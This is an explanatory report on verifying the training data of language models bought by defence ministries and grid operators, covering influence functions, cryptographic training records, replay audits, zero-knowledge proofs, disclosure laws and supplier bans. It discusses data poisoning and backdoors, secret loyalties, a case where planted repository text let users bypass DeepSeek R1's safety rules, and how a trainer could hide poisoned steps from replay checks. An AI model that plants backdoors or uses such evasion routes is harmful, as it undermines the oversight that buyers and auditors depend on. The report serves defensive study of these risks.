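Δm ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

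Here ℓ(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document, and its gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the weights would move if they were no longer fitted to that document. The gradient ∇m describes how the gap responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse makes the estimated shift smaller in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. A document gets a high score if removing it would shift the weights in a direction that substantially changes the gap.

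For the operator's model, H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that removing a document changes the weights only slightly. Developers usually stop training large models well before they reach one.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. Computing a gradient for every document in a corpus takes about as much computation as training did, so the study used shortcuts such as first selecting documents by keyword. This could miss a document that shares no words with the behaviour it causes. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens without this step, using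 a model with 8 billion weights. That corpus is about 1% of the size of the operator's. The study found that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated it.

Accuracy is a problem as well as cost. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, reports that estimates from existing methods often agree only weakly with the results of retraining large models. The paper's own method agrees much better, but it works backwards through the whole training run, so it needs the data, their order and the training procedure.

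With only the finished weights, the grid operator could compute ∇m, but not ∇ℓ for documents it has never seen. It could score pages from a public web archive instead. The scores would show which pages could have pushed the model towards the behaviour, but not whether the supplier had trained on them. Public archives also don't contain the supplier's post-training examples, which matter most for testing the political explanation.

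A behaviour caused by a million news stories would be hard to trace even with the whole corpus, because each story might contribute almost nothing. A few hundred planted examples might stand out much more clearly. If the highest scores belonged to 300 pages of flawed code written for American defence contractors, few people would think it was an accident, but the operator would still need to find out whether the supplier wrote those pages or unknowingly collected them from a public forum.

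## Records made during training

The methods covered so far start from a finished model and work without the supplier's help. A supplier can make a later audit much easier by keeping the right records during training. The grid operator's next model could then come with evidence that the supplier trained it only on a particular corpus.

### Committing to the data

The supplier first has to commit to the corpus. It hashes each document, which gives a short code that any edit would change. It then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until only one code is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root. If the supplier publishes the root before training, it can't swap a document without changing the root. To show that a page is among the corpus's 15 billion, the supplier provides the page and about 34 other codes, from which anyone can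 recompute the root.

The root doesn't show that the supplier trained on those documents. To show this, the supplier also has to fix the random numbers used in training, save copies of the weights at intervals (called checkpoints), and let a verifier repeat part of the training. If the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed documents in the listed order and arrives at the next checkpoint, that stretch of the log is probably genuine.

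### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined these ingredients in a scheme called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer has to compute the random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ joins codes end to end. The developer picks the number *r* so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. A public generator then turns *s* into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

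Changing one character in one document therefore changes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. A forger can't choose which documents share a batch, so it can't search for a batch whose gradient matches the one it wants to hide. The rule should also block the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described for simple networks, because a trainer can plant those only by choosing the random numbers.

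Repeating every stretch of training would cost as much as the original run, so Choi and colleagues apply a cheaper test to all of them. It relies on temporary memorisation: models remember text especially well just after training on it, which is also why finished models keep faint traces of the training order. For a document *d* and weights *W*, the test computes

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d)

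M usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint, or skipped the documents it lists for a stretch of training, the jump is missing or weaker. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the documents, which takes 1.3% of the computation used for training. It then reruns the training for the stretches that look suspicious.

The researchers tried this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests detected a log spliced from two runs and a log containing interpolated checkpoints. The tests also distinguished honest stretches of training from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

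Undeclared additions are much harder to catch, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more from GitHub, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. The weights moved further than expected, though, which would prompt a verifier to repeat that stretch. But a stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues would add less than 0.1%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions, including those that insert a backdoor.

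### Training Witnesses

The "witness" that Liu and Sharma proposed in September 2026 records every training step, so that even a small addition has to pass through a recorded step or break the record. A program running beside the training code does the following at each step:

1. It records a sketch of the current weights, a hash of the running totals that the update rule carries forward, and fingerprints of the batch.
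2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new totals.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and uses the result to decide, with a fixed probability such as 1%, whether to replay the step. The trainer has already committed to the entries by then, so it can't cheat only on steps that will escape replay.
4. If the step is selected, the program restores the old weights and totals, runs the declared update again on the declared batch, and compares the results.
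5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the one before, and moves on to a new signing key.

The sketch has to be fast enough to compute at every step. For each weight matrix θ, the program computes θQ, where Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than θ. This might reduce each row of 2,048 weights to 205 numbers. If somebody changes a row by δ, the sketch stays the same only when δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that, if Q has *l* columns drawn at random, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. An attacker therefore can't hide a change to just one or two weights.

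The sketch at the end of one step has to match the sketch at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded step between them. A buyer can also compute the sketch of the weights it received and look for it in the record. If the supplier edited the model after the last recorded step, that sketch should not appear there.

For the data, the program computes a fingerprint of every run of *L* consecutive tokens:

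F = d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod q)

Here the *d*'s are the token numbers, *a* is a fixed number and *q* is a large prime. The grid operator could compute fingerprints for its leaked network plan in the same way and look for them in the record. If a forum user had changed one word, only the runs containing that word would fail to match. A translation or a thorough paraphrase would not match at all.

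An inclusion query checks whether a text was in the training data, and an exclusion query checks whether it was left out. A buyer's access determines how far it can rely on the answers. With open training, the method guards against both undeclared use of a text and false claims about what the developer withheld. With open weights, it guards only against undeclared use, such as training on the questions of a public test. With API access, it guards against neither, because the buyer has no weights to compare with the record. The operator has the weights and a copy of the plan, so it could make the check it cares about most if the supplier had kept a witness.

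Searching the record can be fast. Liu and Sharma's public website stores the fingerprints in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a stored entry. A search that found no match for the plan's fingerprints would therefore be reliable, as long as the record was kept honestly.

The researchers tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They swapped, added or removed training sequences, spreading the changes evenly through the run, and replayed 1% of the steps. The system detected the changes almost every time once they were large enough to count as a realistic poisoning attack. In the reference run, which split a model with 2.02 billion weights across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. If the same slowdown applied to the operator's model, a three-week run would take up to four days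 longer.

It is very uncertain whether these overheads would hold for the operator's model. The researchers measured them over 100 million tokens, and the operator's model has four times as many weights as the one they tested and trained on 150,000 times as many tokens. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody has tried a witness at anything close to that scale.

### Trusting the witness

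The replay takes place on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes that some secure method guarantees that the recording program produces truthful records, but the fast version relies on an obfuscated program containing secret keys, which the researchers assume the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. The program has not had a full professional security audit. A trainer with a strong motive would have months to attack it on machines the trainer controls completely.

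The method also requires the verifier to have the starting weights, and it assumes that the trainer hasn't hidden much information in them. When a developer starts from random numbers, the seed rule in Proof-of-Training-Data would let the verifier generate the same weights. But many developers start from somebody else's model, and even a flawless record of the later training would not reveal a backdoor already in that model.

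A developer could hide data in the training program itself. Malicious pages written into the code for the update rule would never appear in a batch, so the witness saves a closed copy of the update program and measures its size.

### How many bad steps can escape

Suppose that replay always exposes a bad step, and that each step has an independent probability *p* of being replayed. The chance that *k* bad steps all escape is (1 − p)^k. With *p* = 1%, this gives:

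| Bad steps | Chance that all escape replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 250 | 8.1% |
| 300 | 4.9% |

A trainer who hid one poisoned document in each of 250 steps would probably get caught. But the smaller Olmo 3 model used 4 million tokens per batch, so all 250 documents would easily fit in one batch, and the trainer would have a 99% chance of avoiding replay. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random, so putting them all in one batch might work less well. Even with ten steps of 25 documents each, though, the trainer would escape nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those ten steps, the program would have to replay about 26% of the run.

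Liu and Sharma's own bound is far weaker than this formula. For the worst case, they prove only that *k* bad steps escape with a probability of at most about

(1 − p × g/N)^k

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *g* is the smallest number of weights that a change can alter without affecting the sketch. The extra factor appears because the replay check compares the sketches, the full running totals and a single randomly chosen weight. If a change leaves the sketch and the totals alone, the check catches it only when it happens to pick an altered weight.

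With the sketch of 205 numbers per row, *g* would be 206. For a model with 2.02 billion weights and *p* = 1%, the guaranteed chance of catching 300 bad steps is then about one in 3 million, compared with 95% under the simple formula.

For ordinary cheating, the chance of escaping detection should be much closer to the simple formula. Training on an undeclared document normally changes the running totals as well as the weights, and the proof then limits the chance of escape to 1 − *p* per step. The weak bound matters when a trainer edits a few weights directly and leaves everything else in order. Liu and Sharma tried to construct changes to a 100-million-weight model that the sketch would miss, by optimising against it, but it detected all the changes they report. This is encouraging, but they tested particular attacks, and the proof doesn't rule out better ones.

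### Repeating steps on another machine

An outside auditor who repeats a step and compares all the weights avoids both the weak bound and the need to trust a program on the supplier's computers. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such a system for fine-tuning. After the supplier seals its records and checkpoints, a source of randomness that it can't predict determines which steps the auditor will repeat.

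The supplier must not know in advance which training steps the auditor will repeat, because it could then do those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. If the auditor repeats ten of 200 steps, chosen at random, the chance of selecting at least one bad step is 5% if there is one bad step, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or unusually large updates. In their tests, this priority group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps where the supplier had skipped the update. Focusing on the group cut audit time by 49% in one learning-rate test and 67% in another. When the skipped updates fell outside the group, the audit took 38% longer than with random selection.

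For the grid operator's model, with 4 million tokens per batch, repeating a single step would take only about eight minutes on one chip like those in the earlier estimate. But the auditor may have to repeat many earlier steps to get from the last checkpoint to the chosen step. The auditor also needs to see the data, the weights and the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one proposed answer to this problem of secrecy, in which the two sides run the checks on a neutral group of computers that both trust.

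Comparing weights is most useful when an honest repeat of the training gives exactly the same numbers, but repeats on different types of chips often don't. Chips round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result, and different types of chips split long sums differently. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again leave 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round this to 101.

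In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) kept rounding differences between chips from changing the weights. The trainer worked at a higher precision, rounded the results and logged the direction of rounding wherever another chip might round the other way. An auditor who followed the log got identical weights on three types of GPU, for models with up to 117 million weights. The auditor must first repeat the whole run. If the auditor and trainer then disagree, they can find the first differing step by comparing hashes of their checkpoints halfway through the run, then halfway through the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With a million saved steps, this takes about 20 comparisons.

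Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further by fixing the order of every sum, so that anyone who repeats a training step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple machine should get the same result down to the last bit. They released a model with 1.61 billion weights, its full pre-training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. No single volunteer could check the entire run, so the plan is for many people to certify individual steps. This is the most complete pre-training record so far for a model of that size, but the project's matrix operations run several times slower than the usual ones.

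Reproducing a result on the same type of machine adds less overhead than reproducing it across different types, and *DASH* (2026) reports that it is becoming standard practice in industry. Calculating attention, a central part of language models, deterministically can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, although the paper's scheduling method recovers some of the loss. An auditor who relies on this repeatability needs the same type of hardware as the supplier.

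### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay exposes the training data to the auditor. A supplier that wants to keep that data secret could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The supplier commits to the data and the weights, then proves that the declared training procedure turned one set of weights into the next. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs normally hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which may also be a trade secret.

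To make a proof, the supplier rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations over whole numbers. Multiplying two matrices, for example, produces many sums of products. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of random questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A supplier who starts with a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of the rounds. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is extremely slow because the supplier has to account for every intermediate value.

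*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep-learning models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects recent speeds, some of which appear below. The systems use different hardware and security settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Weights | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A model processed a 2,048-token text correctly | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
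| Attestable | A model generated a text correctly | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step was correct | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model reaches a claimed score on texts the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token check |

Of the entries in this table, only VeriLoRA proves anything about how training changed the weights, and it covers fine-tuning of a small add-on to a fixed model. Proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving the three-week pre-training run of the grid operator's model would take the same thousand chips about 58 years. The ratio would probably be higher, because pre-training changes all the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but again only for fine-tuning, and it doesn't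 give the model's size.

Most of these systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one GPUs normally perform. The equations only work with exact whole-number arithmetic, so researchers first convert the model's rounded decimals into fixed-point numbers. A buyer who wants to know what the supplier's GPUs did would need a proof that also reproduces the GPUs' rounding.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way around both problems. During training, the supplier would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, and a device on the network would record hashes of the traffic between computers. An auditor would later pick random steps and random entries within them, and the supplier would prove only that those entries were correct, including the rounding. For a model with 405 billion weights,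 the researchers estimate this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the calculations repeatable. They also say the design could keep the model's architecture secret.

Nobody has built the design yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of gradients) at a useful scale. The design covers pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, or models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do.

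Random checks of a small share of entries have the same weakness as random replay. In the proposed design, checking 4,605 entries would almost certainly expose a fault affecting 1% of all entries, but could easily miss one affecting a handful.

### Hardware attestation

Trusted hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer system that protects a program from tampering, even by the machine's owner. It can sign a statement about which program it ran, which is called attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists such environments alongside cryptographic proofs as ways to check that an output came from a given program and input.

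The buyer then has to trust the chip's maker, which for a defence ministry may be a foreign company. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all the guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A defence ministry's supplier may have the chips in its own building for years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically to verify training would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

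If an attested program reads batches from a disk without logging anything about them, its signature shows that the declared training code ran, but not which documents it processed. Akgül and colleagues make the same point and suggest combining trusted hardware with commitments to the data. For instance, a supplier could run the witness's recording program inside a trusted environment rather than rely on obfuscation. The buyer would then have to trust the chip instead of the secrecy of keys hidden in software.

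*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes putting devices on the network to capture evidence of what the computers did. Inspectors would repeat random samples of that work on machines cut off from the internet. The paper keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option for when they mature.

### Harmful data in a valid record

All these methods aim to show that a supplier trained on the data it committed to. If a stranger posted 250 malicious pages on a forum and an honest supplier collected them, the supplier would commit to those pages, train on them and produce a perfect record. Xia and colleagues explicitly state that *ReplayAudit* is not meant to catch harmful data that a supplier has properly committed to. Number lists that carry a teacher model's traits would also pass, since the record would contain exactly the numbers the supplier used.

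The record also doesn't establish who wrote a document. The supplier could add signed evidence that a page came from a particular website, but Allen and colleagues note that this can't show that the website's content was correct. If the supplier publishes only fingerprints of the text, the operator can look up documents it already has but can't read the rest for anything suspicious.

The record becomes more useful when somebody discovers a problem later. Suppose investigators find a set of forum posts written to sabotage switching plans. Any operator whose model has a trustworthy witness could compute the posts' fingerprints and find out whether the model had trained on them. If the supplier has also kept the data, their order and its checkpoints, it could estimate how much the posts changed the model's behaviour, either by using data attribution or by retraining without them.

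## What defence and infrastructure buyers rely on

Few developers keep training records that an outsider can check, so armed forces and infrastructure operators mostly read what suppliers disclose, refuse models from certain countries, commission tests, or limit what a model can do once it is running. Governments have begun to write some of these practices into law.

### What sets these buyers apart

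Unlike most companies that buy language models, defence ministries and grid operators may well have enemies willing to spend years preparing to make those models fail. The US, Russia, China and Israel all use or are adopting AI to support military decisions, and Probasco (2026) warns in *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting the data behind such systems could become a military strategy.

For defence and infrastructure buyers, the worst AI failures are rare but very costly. If an AI office assistant gets one request in 1,000 wrong and each mistake costs $50 to fix, mistakes cost an average of five cents per request. If a grid operator uses a model to write switching plans and one plan in a million causes a $200 million blackout, the average cost is $200 per plan. The operator would need to test about three million randomly chosen plans without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure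 rate was below one in a million.

Many of these buyers run models on networks with no internet connection. A model on such a network can't send data to its developer, and the developer can't change it or switch it off. But a backdoor trigger can still arrive in a manual or work order that somebody loads onto the network. Fixes also take longer to install because the network is isolated.

Infrastructure operators keep equipment for decades. They won't keep a model that long, but an operator that has approved one for safety-related work may not want to repeat the approval every few months. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published weights for as long as they like, and the supplier may delete its training data or go out of business.

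Often the buyer doesn't choose the model. The grid operator might buy maintenance software from a company that licensed a chatbot from a second company, which had fine-tuned an open-weight model from a third. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted over 2.5 million of them in February 2026, according to the commentary published by RUSI. Buyers at the end of such a chain may lack the contractual power to get answers from the companies at its start.

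### Three threats

A hostile developer controls the corpus, the random numbers, the weights and everything it tells the buyer, so its documents prove very little unless somebody else can verify them. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider political bias the least worrying kind of subversion because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They worry more about backdoors, and they think future models might have "secret loyalties" that lead them to pursue an attacker's aims in many situations without a trigger.

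An honest developer may train on data that a stranger has poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They report that DeepSeek trained R1 on this text, and that the text then let users get around the model's safety rules. Such a developer has good reason to help an investigation, and its records are useful, but it may not know that anything is wrong. If the attacker is one of the developer's own employees, the developer may have kept its records just as honestly, but the attacker may also have been able to change the weights or the training code.

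An honest developer may also have to obey a government. Chinese censorship rules are the clearest example, and CrowdStrike suspects that training DeepSeek to follow them accidentally made its code less secure for some customers. The article in The Strategist points out that the US and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia and Britain, can also legally compel technology companies to give intelligence agencies access and, in some cases, to build new capabilities into their products. A government can apply this pressure after the buyer has chosen a model, and may forbid the developer to tell anyone.

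### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, including for open-weight models. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

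The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a summary to cover every stage of training. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text supplied, or the top 5% or 1,000 domains for small companies. If they trained on text from another company's model that is on the market, they must name that model. This would help the grid operator, since a model can pass on hidden traits through the text it writes.

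For each type of data, such as text or images, the template has developers pick one of three very broad size ranges. They can describe most private datasets in general terms, and they aren't required to give the exact mix of sources. The token count and rounded percentages in the grid operator's one-page data statement are already more precise than the template requires.

If the network plan leaked on a large public forum, the operator might find the forum's domain on the list. It would know that the developer had collected something from the forum, but not whether that included the plan. An attacker's small website might not be on the list.

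The list also depends on how a developer measures size. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that the method was unclear, and WilmerHale notes that developers could count file size, tokens or something else. An hour of video takes up roughly a gigabyte, about the same as 250,000 forum pages of 1,000 tokens each. A developer that ranked all its sources together by file size could therefore fill the list with video sites. The Commission asks for a list that represents the different types of data, which should prevent the most extreme cases.

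Models that pass through several companies are a bigger problem. A company that modifies a model enough to count as its new provider only has to name the original model and describe the data it added. If the original came out before August 2025, its developer may not have published a summary yet. The grid operator could receive a complete and accurate summary that covers a few thousand fine-tuning examples but none of the 15 trillion tokens used to pre-train the original model.

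Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of public models from Switzerland, scored highest for transparency at 92.9%, while Phi-4's document scored 33.3%. Where the template asks whether the developer trained on public data, Phi-4's document read "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Google has since published a summary for Gemma 4.

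A buyer can learn little from a summary with a high score. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, scored 100% for transparency about its data sources, but the template requires little detail about licensed data. The scores are also based on reading the documents, so they don't show whether a summary matches the training corpus.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. A tip from an employee is probably more likely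 to expose a false summary than anything in the template.

The Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, so a developer that builds a model solely for an army does not have to publish a summary. A ministry that buys a commercial model can still read that model's public summary. The grid operator is a civilian buyer. If its tool counts as a safety component of the electricity supply, the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems will also apply. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027.

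### California's law and bills of materials

California's law on training-data transparency, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, when they collected the data, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material.

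The description applies to whole datasets, so a developer can comply without identifying any individual document. The law also exempts systems built for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to federal bodies. As in Europe, the public gets the least information about models built specifically for the military.

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. Governments have promoted such inventories for software because they speed up the search for known flaws. When somebody finds a security flaw in version 2.3 of a software library, an organisation with good inventories can look up which of its products contain that version. An AI bill of materials would add the base model, the datasets and the companies that supplied them. Two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for models and datasets.

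Inventories are most useful when the problem is a named component, such as a model. If a government bans DeepSeek's models, an operator with complete inventories can find every product built on one. But if the problem is 250 pages in Common Crawl, inventories would hardly narrow the search, because so many of them would list Common Crawl. To trace those pages, an inventory would need fingerprints of individual documents, which would make it similar to the cryptographic records that researchers are developing.

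A bill of materials is also limited by what the supplier knows. A company that sells a fine-tuned model can't scan the weights for datasets the way a software company can scan its code for libraries, so it has to copy whatever the original developer disclosed.

### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes guidance on AI supply chains that agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, have endorsed. It updated the guidance in March 2026. It advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, prefer reputable suppliers, test a model before use and periodically afterwards, keep a register of approved versions, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs for anything unusual. American security agencies gave related advice on protecting training data in May 2025.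 Suppliers have no duty to provide what buyers request on the basis of this advice.

According to the guidance, poisoning is hard to detect in large datasets, especially if somebody altered the data at the source. Hashes and digital signatures show only that a file matches what the source published, so they can't detect changes made before publication. The grid operator can use a hash to check that nobody tampered with the weights during the download, but a model with a backdoor from pre-training would pass the check.

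Other recommendations suit small models better than large ones. The directorate describes reproducible builds, in which a buyer receives the components and instructions, builds its own copy of the product and compares it with the supplier's. To do this, the grid operator would have to train the model for three weeks on a thousand chips.

The directorate also suggests training several models on different data and looking for disagreements. The operator could get some of the benefit cheaply by having two existing models from unrelated suppliers draft each switching plan. If only one model had a backdoor, the plans would probably differ when the trigger appeared. But if both suppliers had trained on the same poisoned pages from Common Crawl, both models might make the same dangerous mistake.

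The table shows what each kind of assurance can contribute to the four audit questions.

| Assurance | Composition | Membership | Provenance | Hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Types of data and very broad sizes | Large public datasets and main web domains, but not documents | Main sources, and some of the models that wrote data | Illegal content filtering only |
| California's law | General description | No | Sources or owners of datasets | No |
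| AI bill of materials | Depends on the detail given | Named datasets | Base model and suppliers | Helps find affected products after a discovery |
| Hash of the weights | No | No | Shows that the file matches the supplier's | No |
| Testing and monitoring | No | No | No | May catch bad behaviour if it appears |

### Excluding suppliers by country

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation covered where the models come from, their data and training, and how companies acquire them. The committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

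The House Homeland Security Committee mainly argues for acting early. It recalls that a congressional committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee expects models to be harder to replace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committee also argues that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations miss. If buyers can't tell from the weights whether a model is safe, it makes some sense to judge the model by who could have tampered with it.

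The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, a standard for where models come from, and an AI bill of materials (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Current federal restrictions are narrower. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but agencies can request exceptions and national-security systems are exempt (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). It rests on a 2018 law that divides the power to exclude suppliers. The Director of National Intelligence decides for intelligence systems and the Secretary of Defense for defence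 systems (Mondaq, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*).

The No Adversarial AI Act would impose a wider ban, covering all models from adversary countries in federal systems. It had not passed when its sponsor, Moolenaar, welcomed the DeepSeek order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He accused DeepSeek of helping China to spy, steal and get around export controls on chips. Running the weights on an isolated network would address much of the spying concern, but not the risk of a backdoor.

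The main problem with a ban is that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its training data. Someone who posts poisoned text on a public forum can reach American developers as easily as Chinese ones. Origin can also be hard to define. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers, and a buyer might take it for an American product, although it has much the same biases as R1. A ban does reduce the chance that a developer is hostile or under pressure from one particular government, and it is easy to apply when a good alternative exists. But the House report concludes that the US lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price buyers want.

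### Requiring proof of provenance

The Strategist article recommends that foreign AI models used in defence and other sensitive government work should come with verifiable training-data provenance. The supplier would have to produce the evidence, since no one else can. Buyers would need to set this condition before training begins, because nobody can make a trustworthy record of it afterwards. A single grid operator has little influence over a large developer, but a group of defence ministries might persuade one to start keeping records.

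With such records, a ministry that learned of poisoned pages could replace only the models trained on them, instead of replacing all its models as a precaution. But an accurate record can list harmful pages, such as the 250 malicious documents in the article's example, without anyone noticing that they are harmful. A ministry that enforced the condition strictly would also have to give up most of the leading commercial models.

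It isn't clear what a supplier would have to show about its training data. Sackley writes in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that Britain has no standard or certification for a trusted training dataset and no single body responsible for the problem. Without a standard, officials under pressure to buy might accept a summary like the EU's, which describes provenance but doesn't let anybody verify it.

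### Building models at home

A government has far more power over a domestic developer than over a foreign one. It can vet staff, inspect data centres and prosecute anybody who lies to it. Using a domestic developer also removes the risk that another state will pressure the developer. The Strategist article makes this case for Australia and proposes a licensing system that would let local developers train on copyrighted work in return for payment. In September 2026, the US Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

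Smaller countries may have to accept weaker models. According to the article, Maincode's Matilda is Australia's only domestically trained language model, and it isn't a frontier system. A weaker model might be good enough for a narrow job like drafting switching plans. But a domestic developer who trains on Common Crawl is exposed to the same poisoned pages as any other developer who uses it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

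A domestic supplier also keeps some influence over its model, and in 2026 the US government treated that influence as a security risk. Anthropic had supplied Claude for national-security work on terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

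Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's reasons, as the appeals court described them. Besides the refusal, a Pentagon memo cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also said that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, which the Pentagon took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

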